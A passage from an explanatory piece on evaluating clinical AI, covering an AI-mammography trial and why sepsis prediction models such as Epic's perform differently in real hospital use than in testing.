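The trial still provides much better evidence for deployment than a test on stored images, because it measured what happened when radiologists used the AI in a working service, with a fair comparison group. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. A clinic that uses the same software but has two readers for every mammogram, or one reader for all of them, would be running a different service from the one in the trial.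 The women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, so a buyer should also check whether the supplier has changed the software since.

### Why test results and real use differ

The most familiar reason a system does worse in real use is that the data differ from those it was assessed on. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that Epic's first sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. The data can also change within one hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported getting too many. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but overstretched staff can struggle even with accurate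 alerts.

A different workflow can cause problems even if the patients are the same. The newer sepsis model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and some hospitals take and process blood faster than others. Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used a device triggered recalls more often than any other kind of problem. Researchers would miss such problems if they operated the device themselves during testing.

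Users can also change their behaviour in response to a system, which can distort measurements of its performance. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ damage. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to meet this definition, which can make the model look more accurate than it is. The effect was probably small in their study, because sepsis rates stayed steady and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

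Sometimes the system itself has changed since the test. Each of the four health systems had tuned the new sepsis model on its own patients, so a hospital that installs it without tuning can't rely on their results. In Amsterdam, correcting for bias produced a new model, which the city had to test on fresh applications.

Finally, the assessment may have measured the wrong thing, as Epic's did when it relied on billing codes. Even the clinical definition that replaced them may date the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians who read descriptions based on eight real cases would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patient met that definition. At Emory, the new model typically gave its warning only 1.9 hours before patients met it, which might be too late to help. But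 the surveyed clinicians already knew to look for sepsis. On Emory's wards, where clinicians lacked that advantage, the model's correct warnings still typically came 1.4 hours before clinicians first ordered a relevant test or antibiotics.
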